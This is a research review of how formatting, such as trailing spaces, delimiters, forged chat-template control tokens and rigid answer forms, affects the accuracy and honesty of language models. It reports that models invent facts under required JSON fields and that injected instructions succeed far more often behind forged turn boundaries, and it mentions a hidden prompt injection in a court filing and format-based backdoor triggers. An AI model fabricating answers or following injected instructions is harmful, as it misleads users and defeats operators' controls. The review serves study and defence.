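# Formatting Tokens as Attacks on the Honesty of Language Models

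## How models read formatting, and what counts as an attack on honesty

A large language model continues text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a bit of whitespace. Before the model runs, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. The model receives only these numbers. Some of them stand for things a human reader barely notices, such as a space at the end of a line, a second line break, or the asterisks around a bold word. Tokens like these, which a writer could change without changing what the text means to a person, are called formatting tokens.

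Changing a formatting token changes a model's input, which can change its reply. The difference is often harmless, but a stray space or a rigid answer format could lead a model to invent facts, deny what it would otherwise state correctly, or produce content its developer has forbidden, and someone could cause this on purpose. Judging this risk requires some knowledge of how text reaches a model and a testable definition of dishonesty.

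### From text to tokens

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in two stages. Fixed rules first split the text into chunks, roughly one per word. Within each chunk, the tokenizer starts from single bytes and goes down an ordered list of merges, joining each listed pair wherever it occurs. The list reflects which pairs are frequent in ordinary text, so a common word ends up as one token and a rare word as several. Merges never cross chunk boundaries, so a token can be at most one chunk long (*TokEval*, 2026).

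The splitting rules usually put a space in the same chunk as the word after it, so most models' vocabularies consist of tokens with a leading space. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) traces errors in word probabilities to this fact. The purpose of the arrangement is to use fewer tokens. *Lost in Space* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2025) explains that a text of n words could take 2n − 1 tokens instead of n if every space had its own token. However, the same word can then have more than one token. The paper notes that in the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.1, "culture" is token 7829 with a leading space and token 70905 without one. Similarly, OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* shows that "red" and "Red" after a space and "Red" at the start of a sentence are three different tokens. The token numbers don't show the shared spelling,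 so the model has to learn the connection from its training data.

A lone space is rare under this scheme, because a space nearly always attaches to the word after it. In a longer run of spaces, the usual rules split off the last one so that it can attach to the next word, according to *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025). In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) ran 10,000 samples of web text through the tokenizers of eight open models and found that, for every tokenizer, a lone space was most often followed by a number.

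For example, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, gave GPT-2, a 2019 model, an opening quotation mark followed by the start of a proverb, and then the same text with one space added at the end.

| Prompt | Tokens after the quotation mark, with their numbers | Most likely continuation |
|---|---|---|
| In the kingdom of the blind, the | In (818), the (262), kingdom (13239), of (286), the (262), blind (7770), comma (11), the (262) | one-eyed man is king |
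| The same, plus a final space | the same eight tokens, then a lone space (220) | ills of the world are seen |

The two prompts look identical on a screen. Without the final space, GPT-2 gives the token for "one" with a leading space a probability of 0.98. With the final space, the prompt already contains that space as token 220, so the proverb can continue only with the token for "one" without a leading space. GPT-2 gives that token a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which makes the proverb's ending about two million times less likely.

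GPT-2 had learned the proverb, but as a different sequence of tokens. Many token sequences can spell the same text, but a model trains only on the one its tokenizer produces, and the tokenizer practically never separates a space from the next word. Hayase and colleagues found the same effect when a prompt stops partway through a word. The small model OLMo2-1B is far less likely to complete "Hello wor" with "ld" than to follow "Hello" with "world". *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) attributes the standard advice not to end a prompt with a space to this "partial token problem".

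The example may not carry over to a modern chatbot, for two reasons. First, some tokenizers collapse tabs, line breaks and runs of spaces into one space, while others preserve every character (*TokSuite*, 2025), so an edit that changes one model's input may leave another's unchanged. Second, GPT-2 had no chat template, so the added space came at the very end of its input. In a chatbot, other tokens usually follow the user's text.

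### The template around a message

*Chat templates*, part of the documentation for Hugging Face's widely used software library, stresses that chat models, like other language models, only continue a sequence of tokens. A conversation starts as a list of messages, each labeled with a role, which is "system" for the operator's instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. A chat template turns this list into one sequence and adds control tokens, which are reserved tokens that mark where each message begins and ends and whose it is. The user's question comes after the operator's instructions and is followed by a closing marker and, usually, a marker that opens the assistant's turn. If the developer leaves out this last marker, Hugging Face warns, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

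Every model family has its own markers. Hugging Face shows two chat models that use different markers even though both are built on Mistral-7B, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that different families mark the same role with entirely different token sequences. Models depend on these details. OpenAI states that its open-weight gpt-oss models will not work correctly outside the format they were trained on.

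Only the template should be able to write control tokens. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) audited the tokenizers of 256 popular open-weight chat models and found that all of them turn a marker typed into a message into the real control token. Anyone who can type a message to these models can therefore also write a turn boundary. An optional setting meant to prevent this still left 56.6% of the tokenizers vulnerable, mostly because it misses the markers around tool calls and reasoning.

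### Three things that go by the name of formatting

Researchers use "formatting" for characters in a prompt, such as line breaks, for the control tokens of a template, and for the answer format, which is the required form of the reply. Characters in a prompt are the purest case, since one line break and two mean the same thing to a person. Control tokens carry meaning only for the model, because they determine whose words count as instructions.

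Answer formats differ from other formatting because they can rule out replies. A developer may ask for a certain form or enforce it by constrained decoding, in which the software blocks every token that the form does not allow. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave models a social-media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies and asked what the public thought of it. A model answering in prose can say that there is no evidence. When the form had a required sentiment field and no escape value (an entry such as "insufficient evidence"), ten of the thirteen models invented a sentiment every time. A person filling in the form would also notice the missing option, so it is a stretch to call this formatting meaningless, and the result does not show that spaces and line breaks have similar effects. Some answer formats, however, differ only in ways a person could not see. Hamilton and Mimno restricted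 Llama 3.1 8B to the digits 1 to 5, and its rating for the same pair of words changed depending on whether the digits had a leading space.

### What counts as an honesty failure

A model fails at honesty when it says something it has reason to think is false, or when it fabricates, which means asserting something as fact without any basis in its input or knowledge.

Claims about what a model believes need a test to support them. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first uses a prompt that gives the model a motive to misstate a proposition. It then asks about the proposition three times in neutral terms, adds two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions, and credits the model with a belief only if these answers agree. It counts a reply to the first prompt as a lie if it contradicts that belief, and counts the belief as inaccurate if it contradicts the facts. *The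 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" if researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true.

Ren and colleagues also require an intent to make the receiver believe the falsehood, though they build this intent into their scenarios and do not check for it. Experiments on formatting are better off without this condition, because a line break gives a model no motive to deceive, and any intent to deceive is the attacker's. Fabrication is easier to test because testing for it does not require knowing what the model believes. Usman used inputs that lack the information needed for an answer, such as a support ticket for a phone call that nobody transcribed. Any statement about the caller's mood is then invented.

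A model that consistently gives the wrong year for a treaty is mistaken, not dishonest. If it gives the right year in one layout and the wrong year in another, the new layout may have led it to contradict what it knows, or may simply have impaired its recall. A single comparison cannot distinguish the two. A reasonable check is to repeat the neutral questions in the new layout. If the model gives the wrong year there too, it is mistaken. Scoring rules can make results even harder to interpret. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, marked a reply incorrect whenever the scoring program could not read it. Microsoft's Phi-4, asked for bare JSON (a plain-text format for data), began 85.3% of its replies with a markdown code fence and scored 0.7% accuracy. That score reflects a failure to follow the format and is almost no evidence of whether the answers were true.

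Refusal is honest as long as it is open. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lets the model decline to share information but not lie. "I won't discuss that" is a refusal. "I have no information on that", from a model that answers the same question in another layout, is a false statement and an honesty failure. Vagueness is harder to classify. Ren and colleagues count evasive replies separately from lies, while Anthropic treats deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. A format that made clear answers vague would seem harmless under the first rule and serious under the second, so an experimenter should choose the rule beforehand. A single reply can also combine an honest statement with an unsupported one. On the untranscribed calls, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote in one field that no quote was available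 and in another reported the customer as "frustrated".

An output violates policy if it is forbidden, whether or not it is true. Accurate instructions for a weapon break the rules without deceiving the person who asked. Requests for disinformation, such as the one Lin and colleagues used for a message that spreads fake news, are harder to classify because the output is both false and forbidden. Ren and colleagues include such requests in their test of lying because the text could deceive somebody else. Anthropic applies honesty only to sincere assertions, which excludes a falsehood written on request, though it may well be harmful. Anthropic's definition is more useful for studying formatting. Without it, every broken safeguard that yields a false text would also count as evidence of dishonesty, and nobody could tell whether the formatting had made the model break a rule or be dishonest.

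### Measuring the effect

The basic tool is the matched pair: two prompts that ask the same thing and differ only in the formatting under test. Let F(f) be the share of items on which a model fabricates in format f, and F(0) the share in the original format. The effect of the format is

Δ(f) = F(f) − F(0).

If a model fabricates on 4 of 100 items with the original formatting and on 19 of the same 100 after the formatting changes, the effect is 15 percentage points. The difference can be zero even if ten items start producing fabrications and ten others stop, so it helps to report both counts. A single changed reply doesn't prove that the formatting had an effect, because replies also vary by chance. When Mehta ran identical prompts five times each, 42.3% of them produced more than one distinct answer.

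The average of Δ(f) over many formats describes what happens to people who come across formats at random, while the worst case, the largest Δ(f), describes what happens when someone picks the format. If nine formats out of ten do nothing and the last adds 60 points, the average is 6 points, but an attacker will try all ten and keep the one that works. Mehta measured the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst of five prompt wrappers and found that it averaged 0.024 for one model and 0.763 for another. Mehta advised testers to publish the lowest and highest scores beside the mean, and warned that others could use such measures to search for adversarial wrappers, in that case ones that inflate scores.

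Chance can inflate the worst case measured across many formats. If 50 formats all leave the true fabrication rate at 10% and each is tested on 100 items, the highest measured rate will typically be near 17%, an apparent effect of seven points that is due to chance alone. Testing the winning format again on fresh items corrects for this. The worst case also depends on whether the attacker must use one format for all questions or can choose a new one for each. Choosing per question can never do worse and may do much better.

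### Who controls the formatting

A user controls the characters of a message, can ask for an answer in a particular form, and can tailor both to the question. On many open-weight models, a user can also type working control tokens. But a user normally cannot place anything after the template's closing markers, which rules out a well-known attack. Lin and colleagues found that adding one space led most of their eight open models to answer harmful requests, but they put the space at the very end of the template and assumed an adversary who could modify the template.

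Someone who writes a document that the model reads, such as a web page or a court filing, can use similar methods but has less information. The text enters the prompt through a search or a tool, so the writer must guess what question will accompany it. If the document contains typed control markers, the tokenizers that Yang and colleagues audited convert those into control tokens too.

Developers have the most direct control because they write the template and the answer form. Few of them are attackers, so the likelier danger is an accident, such as a required field with no escape value or a stray space at the end of a template. Lin and colleagues discovered their effect through an accident of this kind in another experiment. An attacker could also act deliberately, for instance by altering a template in a public software library that many developers use.

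A supplier of training data acts much earlier, by pairing a certain format with a certain behaviour in the examples a model learns from. The format can then become a trigger, a feature of the input that reliably causes the behaviour. A trigger planted on purpose is called a backdoor. The supplier doesn't have to be involved when the model is in use, as long as the format appears in the input.

### Formatting and hidden instructions

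Attacks through formatting are easy to confuse with attacks through hidden text. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reported on a litigant in Connecticut who filled court papers with instructions in white 3-point type, telling any AI system that read them to side with the filing. A court employee noticed the odd white space, and the judge said that the court does not use AI to process documents. The typography served only to hide the words from people. Any effect on an AI system would have come from the words themselves, so a paraphrase would have worked about as well, and anyone who copies the text into a plain document can read the instruction. A formatting attack that uses a trailing space, by contrast, contains no message to read or paraphrase.

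An attack can combine an injected instruction with formatting that makes the model more likely to follow it. Yang and colleagues gave five open-weight models the same injected instruction and varied only what came before it. The instruction succeeded 62.5% of the time with nothing before it, 93.0% after misspelled imitations of a turn boundary, and 99.9% after real control tokens. The gap grew when the system message told the model to treat the user's text as data. Under that system message, Llama 3.1 8B followed the bare instruction in 4.1% of cases and the one behind a forged boundary in 98.3%.

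## Experiments that change only the layout of the prompt

Most experiments on prompt layout measure accuracy by giving a model the same exam in several layouts and comparing the scores. A lower score shows that the layout mattered. But these exams are mostly multiple choice and rarely let a model say that it does not know, so it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether a wrong answer was a false claim or a forced guess.

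### One character between examples

Exam prompts often show a model a few solved questions before the real one, with a delimiter between questions. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only this delimiter in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, testing a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols on four open models. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst delimiters. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to mathematics, and the other two are shorter multiple-choice tests.

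| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

The "±23%" that the paper's abstract gives for MMLU is the distance from the lowest score to the highest, not 23 points in either direction. Gemma scored 60.2% on MMLU with an exclamation mark between the examples and 30.8% with a question mark, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Larger models weren't reliably less affected, since the larger Llama had the smallest gap on MMLU and the largest on CommonsenseQA.

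Most delimiters gave similar scores, but the effect was large in the worst case. For the smaller Llama on MMLU, the standard deviation across all 30 delimiters was only 3.7 points, while the score with a line break was 12 points above the mean.

Changing only the whitespace in a prompt can greatly change a model's accuracy. Su and colleagues tested models on Banking77, a test in which a model sorts messages into categories. They replaced the category names with codes such as "class_00", so the model could learn the categories only from the examples. The smaller Llama's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples. A space makes it hard to tell where one example ends, and measurements of attention suggest that a line break helps the model attend to the relevant example.

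Su and colleagues conclude that the choice of delimiter can put any model in the lead. Their full MMLU results support this only if each model can have a different delimiter. When the three small models share a delimiter, Qwen comes first with 25 of the delimiters, Gemma with five and Llama with none. Llama comes first if its prompt uses a line break (52.0%) while Qwen's uses a hash sign (41.5%) and Gemma's a question mark (30.8%). A dishonest tester could choose the delimiters this way, but a leaderboard with one fixed prompt would not put Llama first.

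Adding a line to the prompt that names the delimiter raised the average score in all nine comparisons. The gain was 5 points or less in six of them, but it was 14.2 points for Qwen on MMLU and 27.9 for the smaller Llama on CommonsenseQA. Su and colleagues call this a gain in robustness. However, the worst case did not reliably improve, so the added line helps an ordinary user more than it hinders an attacker. The smaller Llama's gap between delimiters barely changed on MMLU, from 18.3 to 17.5 points, and grew from 29.1 to 46.4 on CommonsenseQA, because some delimiters gained much more than others.

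The choice of delimiter hardly affects some models. Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on a public instruction dataset, and its MMLU scores then ranged from 57.0% to 58.1% across all 30 delimiters. They did not publish its scores from before the fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the training removed the sensitivity.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied spacing, separators and capitalization and found differences of up to 76 points on some tasks.

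### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Su and colleagues scored the open models by comparing the probabilities that each model gave to the answer options, rather than by reading written replies. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this method exaggerates sensitivity to the prompt, because a model may be marked wrong even if it would have given the right answer in other words. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded prompts for each benchmark. Under probability scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model judged the written replies instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

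Hua and colleagues varied the wording of their prompts, so the result may not carry over to delimiters, though a comparison of absolute scores suggests it might. In Su's experiment, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 48% on ARC-Challenge, while the older Qwen2 7B reached 86% when Hua and colleagues had a model judge its replies. Better scoring does not remove the effect entirely. Human raters checked 300 questions, and for 27% of them the same model was right under some prompts and wrong under others.

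GPT-4o had the largest MMLU gap in Su's study, 46 points, but that figure should be read with particular caution because OpenAI's interface did not supply the probabilities. Su and colleagues instead used a search pattern to extract the answer letter from the written reply. Their first pattern misread the replies, and they do not say how many the second one missed.

Mehta measured this kind of loss directly. Four open models gave 140,000 replies to questions from seven tests, using five wrappers: a plain request, JSON, labeled lines, labeled lines between begin and end markers, and a scratchpad followed by an answer. Mehta computed the gap between the best and worst wrapper in accuracy and in parseability, the share of replies from which the scoring program can extract an answer. The table gives both gaps in percentage points, averaged over the tests.

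| Model | Accuracy gap | Parseability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

The models with large accuracy gaps are the ones whose replies the program often could not parse. In a regression that controlled for model, test and wrapper, a 10-point fall in parseability was associated with an 8-point fall in accuracy. A model that knew 80% of the answers would lose about this much accuracy if every reply the program could not parse were marked wrong. Qwen's replies nearly always parsed, and its accuracy gap was so small that sampling noise may explain part of it.

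The design also made parsing failures likely. The wrappers change more than layout because they prescribe the form of the answer. Mehta cut off every reply after 24 tokens, so a model that used the scratchpad could easily reach the limit before giving its answer.

A parsing failure like those caused by Phi-4's code fences is not dishonesty. The program records a zero whether the fence contains the right answer, a wrong one or an admission that the model does not know, so studying honesty requires reading the rejected replies. An attacker could use such a fence to break software that expects bare JSON, but that would be an attack on reliability rather than honesty.

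### Extra spaces inside the question

Some edits to a prompt change the model's answer itself. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a paper on a tool for making harmless edits to prompts, lists 12 ARC-Challenge questions on which a small edit turned a right answer into a wrong one. One of the four kinds of edit was a doubled space. The answer options stayed the same, and the scoring compared probabilities, so parsing did not cause the errors. Tran chose the 12 cases as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often such edits change an answer.

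Tran also found that average accuracy can hide such changes. Swapping easily confused words in the questions changed around fifty answers on each model but barely changed accuracy, because the edit corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. Tran gives no such count for the doubled space.

The best evidence on whitespace outside exams comes from medicine. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine kinds of change to patients' messages that should not affect medical advice, such as typos, capital letters, more emotional wording and extra whitespace. For the whitespace version, a script inserted one to three spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of the positions in the text. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each message. Llama 3 8B then classified each reply by whether it recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician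 or using some other clinical resource.

To allow for chance, the study subtracted the rate at which the advice changed when a model answered the original message again. Beyond this baseline, extra whitespace changed the advice on managing at home in 6.4% of cases and on seeing a clinician in 0.9%. It had no clear effect on the third question. The rate at which models wrongly reduced a patient's care rose by 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points. In a separate test with simulated consultations, diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7% to 9%.

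These numbers are worrying for a medical product, but they are weak evidence that formatting can be used to attack a model's honesty. Whitespace inserted at random usually falls inside a word, so "fatigue" can become "fat igue", which is closer to a typo than to a change of layout. The study compared the advice with clinicians' judgments and did not test what the models knew, so the bad advice may be mistaken rather than dishonest. An attacker would also need a particular change to occur reliably, and Gourabathina and colleagues say they do not expect any to.

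### Models of 2026

Newer models still react to how a prompt is arranged, although most experiments on them change more than whitespace. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate film reviews on a five-point scale. Reordering the solved examples, or moving some or all of them after the review, changed 10% to 61.5% of a model's ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell 26 points when the examples came last. Wang and colleagues tested separators only on smaller models, mainly Qwen3 8B. Replacing a connecting line break with a space lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by 7.9 points on average, and adding a tab to the line break lowered it by 3.2.

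The legal study *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on five classification tasks with a prompt that contained solved examples. GPT-5.4's accuracy ranged from 36% to 67%, while two Claude models scored above 87%. On one task, a simpler prompt without examples raised GPT-5.4's accuracy to 92.9%. Removing the examples changes the prompt's content as well as its layout, so this result shows only that a recent model can do badly because of how the prompt is written.

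*Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) found that the format of a document led to inconsistent results in several kinds of automated workflow, including summarization. An inconsistent summary may have dropped a fact or invented one, so a count of inconsistencies does not measure fabrication.

### A direct test of fabrication

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested models on facts from the "Book of Veyra", a script-generated reference work that describes 8,780 invented solar systems, guilds and creatures. No model could know these facts from training, so every correct answer had to come from the prompt. Eliav presented the book in four layouts: markdown with headings and bold labels, the same lines as plain text without the markup, tables, and prose. The prose version rewrites the facts as full sentences, so it changes wording as well as layout.

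Five models received excerpts of up to six lengths, from about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash received all six lengths, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models received excerpts of up to 128,000 tokens. Some questions asked for a fact in the text. Others stated a false figure and asked whether it was right, for example that a star is 500 thousand kilometers wide when the text gives 412 thousand. The rest asked for a fact missing from the text, so any specific answer would be a fabrication.

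No model fabricated an answer in any of the 5,760 replies to questions about absent facts. The models rarely agreed with a false premise. Eliav found only 19 cases in the whole dataset, and the highest rate for any combination of model, layout and length was 8.3% (5 of 60 replies).

Zero observed cases do not prove a rate of zero. If the replies were independent, the highest rate p still compatible with the result at 95% confidence would follow from

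(1 − p)^5760 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/5760 ≈ 0.05%.

But the replies are not independent. Eliav used 120 distinct questions about absent facts, 20 for each length, and asked every model that could take the text each question three times in every layout. A model that declines a question once will probably decline it again. If the repetitions added no information, the sample would be 120 and the bound about 2.5%. The appropriate bound lies between this and the one that treats all replies as independent. For a single model, layout and length, there are 20 questions, and the bound on the same cautious assumption is about 14%. The experiment makes it unlikely that any of these layouts often causes fabrication across models, but one model could still have a weakness that did not show up in these results.

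Eliav cautions that a model that declines every question also scores zero for fabrication. This matters because refusals rose steeply as the text approached the maximum length a model could handle. On the questions with a false premise, Haiku refused 0% at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000. Sonnet 5's refusal rate rose from 15.4% to 78.8% at 512,000 tokens, and Gemini's rose from 0.4% to a peak of 35.0% at 256,000. Eliav suggests that training which penalizes confident errors may have led models to abstain, but did not test this.

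The caveat matters less for shorter texts. With texts of up to 64,000 tokens, which account for 3,600 of the 5,760 replies, every model in every layout answered at least 98% of the questions about facts in the text, so none of them was declining everything. The models did decline questions about facts that the text didn't contain. They were free to do so, whereas Usman's models, which invented a sentiment every time, had to fill in a required field.

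Layout did affect recall in the longest texts. The table shows the share of correct answers for the three cases with the largest differences.

| Model and length | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 tokens | 81.7% | 38.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 tokens | 95.0% | 85.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 66.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 81.7% |

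Haiku's best and worst layouts are 48 points apart. The cleanest comparison is between markdown and plain text, because only the markup differs. Removing the markup lowered Haiku's recall by 43 points. The plain version is about a fifth shorter, so length cannot explain the drop. For Sonnet 5 at 512,000 tokens, removing the markup raised recall by 20 points, so an attacker could not assume that a layout that harms one model will harm another. Before the experiment, Eliav registered two predictions about which layouts would do best, and both were wrong.

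Sonnet's errors at 512,000 tokens come closest to an honesty failure, though it more likely failed to find the passage and reported this sincerely. Three in four of its wrong answers in markdown were statements that the information was insufficient, although the text contained the fact. In plain text it answered 87% of the same questions correctly, so the layout apparently led it to deny having information that it could otherwise find. If it gave the same reply all three times in markdown, it was mistaken rather than dishonest, but the published totals do not show whether it did.

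Eliav also tested whether layout affects how well models follow rules, such as bans on certain words. With 80 rules, almost no reply from any model followed all of them, whatever the layout. Layout mattered mainly for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 40 rules, the share it followed was 18 percentage points lower when the rules were written as prose than as plain text, and its replies often contained a fragment of internal checking instead of the essay. These were style rules, so the result does not show that layout weakens safety rules.

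Layout clearly affects accuracy, and in very long texts it affects refusals, but there is little evidence that it affects fabrication. Eliav compared four ordinary layouts and did not search for a harmful one. Su and colleagues found their largest effects by trying 30 delimiters, but none of these studies ran a comparable search on questions whose answers are missing from the text.

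## Experiments that change only the form of the answer

In Eliav's experiment, no layout led a model to fabricate, but the models could always reply that the text did not contain the fact. An answer format can rule out that reply. Usman tested this in July 2026 by keeping the input and question fixed and changing only the answer format required of thirteen models.

### One question in three forms

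Usman's main inputs are 40 social-media posts on topics such as health, finance and parenting. Each post comes with its number of likes and replies but not the text of the replies, so any specific claim about how people reacted is fabricated.

The model answers in prose, in JSON with an escape value for every field, or in JSON with required fields and no escape values. The table uses one post, with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, as an example for all three forms. The last column gives GPT-5.5's results for all 40 posts.

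| Form | What the model may write | GPT-5.5's typical answer | Fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Two to four sentences | There is no reply data | 1 of 40 |
| JSON with escape values | A sentiment from a fixed list or "insufficient_evidence"; themes or null; a typical reaction or null | The escape values | 0 of 40 |
| JSON with required fields | A sentiment from a fixed list; a minimum number of themes; a typical reaction | Opinion is "mixed", with three themes from the replies | 40 of 40 |

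GPT-5.5's answers in the last row are a clear honesty failure. When the model answers in prose, it writes that it has no replies to summarize, but it makes up a summary when the form has no place for that statement.

A program scores the JSON by checking whether each field holds a concrete value or an escape value, and it separately counts replies that break the form. Prose is harder to score, so Usman used a language model as judge. A second judge from another model family agreed with it on 93% of replies. Comparing prose with JSON therefore also means comparing two scoring methods. The difference in scoring cannot explain a jump from 1 to 40, but it might explain part of a ten-point difference.

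### Results for thirteen models

The table gives the percentage of replies that contained a fabrication. The last column shows the effect of the required form, Δ, in percentage points.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields | Δ, required form against prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 | +2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
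| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 | 92 | 100 | +35 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 | +18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 | +5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 | +8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 | +12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 | −55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 | −8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 | +13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 | +98 |

Ten models fabricated in 100% of their replies when fields were required, but six of them already fabricated in more than 90% of their prose replies, so requiring fields could raise their rates by less than 10 points. Only GPT-5.5 went from almost never fabricating to always doing so. Gemma 4 E4B also showed a sizeable increase, and the remaining increases were 18 points or less.

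The required form had the opposite effect on Haiku 4.5, which invented a reaction in 55% of its prose replies but refused all 40 required forms and explained in prose why it could not fill them in. Opus 4.8 refused 39 of 53. Usman concludes that resistance comes from training, not size, because Sonnet fabricated far more often than both the smaller Haiku and the larger Opus. A comparison of three models can show that resistance does not simply grow with size, but not what produced it.

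With 40 trials, even a perfect record leaves some uncertainty. When all n trials have the same outcome, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is

n / (n + 1.96²), which for n = 40 is 40 / 43.84 ≈ 91%.

GPT-5.5's true rate on posts like these could therefore be from about 91% to 100%. This range applies only to posts of this kind and assumes they are independent, although a script generated them from templates and they resemble one another. Usman, the study's only author, tested just two kinds of input and reached the four closed models through their makers' command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions. Usman argues that such instructions would make the measured effect smaller, but did not test this.

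### When software enforces the form

In the main experiment, the prompt asked for JSON but nothing forced the model to produce it, which is why Haiku could refuse. Many products use constrained decoding instead, which blocks forbidden tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

p′(x) = p(x) / (total probability of all allowed tokens), if x is allowed.

Suppose a model would begin a refusal with probability 0.98, write "mixed" with probability 0.015 and write "positive" with probability 0.005. If the form allows only the last two, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The output no longer shows that the model would almost certainly have declined.

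*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that, given the same prompt and reasoning, enforcing an output format generally improves answers because it moves probability from invalid outputs to valid ones. This argument holds only if the valid outputs include a correct answer. When the evidence is missing, they don't include one unless the format allows a value such as "unknown".

Usman repeated the test on the posts with five open models under enforcement. They fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials without escape values and in every trial with them. In about 200 trials, they never used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the typical reaction, and used it 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. A typical reply among those 12 gave the sentiment as "positive", listed three themes, quoted a reaction that nobody wrote, and then reported insufficient evidence about controversy.

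Usman reads this pattern as evidence that the models notice the escape value but avoid it when using it would mean giving no answer. The 12 cases support this reading only weakly, because they come from just two of the five models. A simpler explanation for most of the result is that the models mostly fail to recognize that the question has no answer, whatever the form, since all five fabricated in 82% to 100% of their prose replies. Testing enforcement on GPT-5.5, Haiku and Opus would be more informative, because these models recognize unanswerable questions at least some of the time. Haiku's score of zero depends entirely on being able to break the form, which enforcement would prevent.

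### Closed lists, free text and contrary instructions

Usman's second domain consists of 20 support tickets for untranscribed calls. GPT-5.5 fabricated in all 20 forms with required fields, but in none of its prose replies or the forms with escape values. In those 20 forms, it always chose a customer mood from the closed list, and it invented complaints in 3. It never invented a quotation, which contradicts the PhantomFill abstract's description of the model quoting customers it never heard.

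Usman's explanation is that a free text field, unlike a closed list, has room for a disclaimer. This is plausible, but the fields also cover different information. A high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts gives some reason to guess that the customer is frustrated, but no hint of the customer's exact words. A better test would have the model report the customer's mood once from a closed list and once in free text.

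The three Claude models fabricated nothing on the tickets in any form. Haiku and Sonnet answered every required form with a refusal in prose, while Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. When the tickets included a transcript, all four closed models filled in every form correctly, so general caution does not explain the refusals. Sonnet had, however, invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of the required forms about posts, so a model's fabrication rate on one kind of input is evidently a poor guide to its rate on another.

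Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to say so explicitly when no reaction data existed. With required fields, the instruction helped only Phi-4, which stopped fabricating completely and filled every field with null. It made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or the two Gemma models, and Opus refrained from fabricating with or without it. In prose answers, the same instruction had cut fabrication from 39% to 4%, but that figure comes from an earlier version of the task. Each model had only ten trials, so even ten fabrications out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

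### Whether models use a way out

Usman writes that all nine open models ignore the escape values, but the study's own table shows an exception. Gemma 4 26B fabricated in 60% of forms with escape values, compared with 88% in prose. Evidence from other tasks suggests that open models can respond strongly to an explicit option not to answer.

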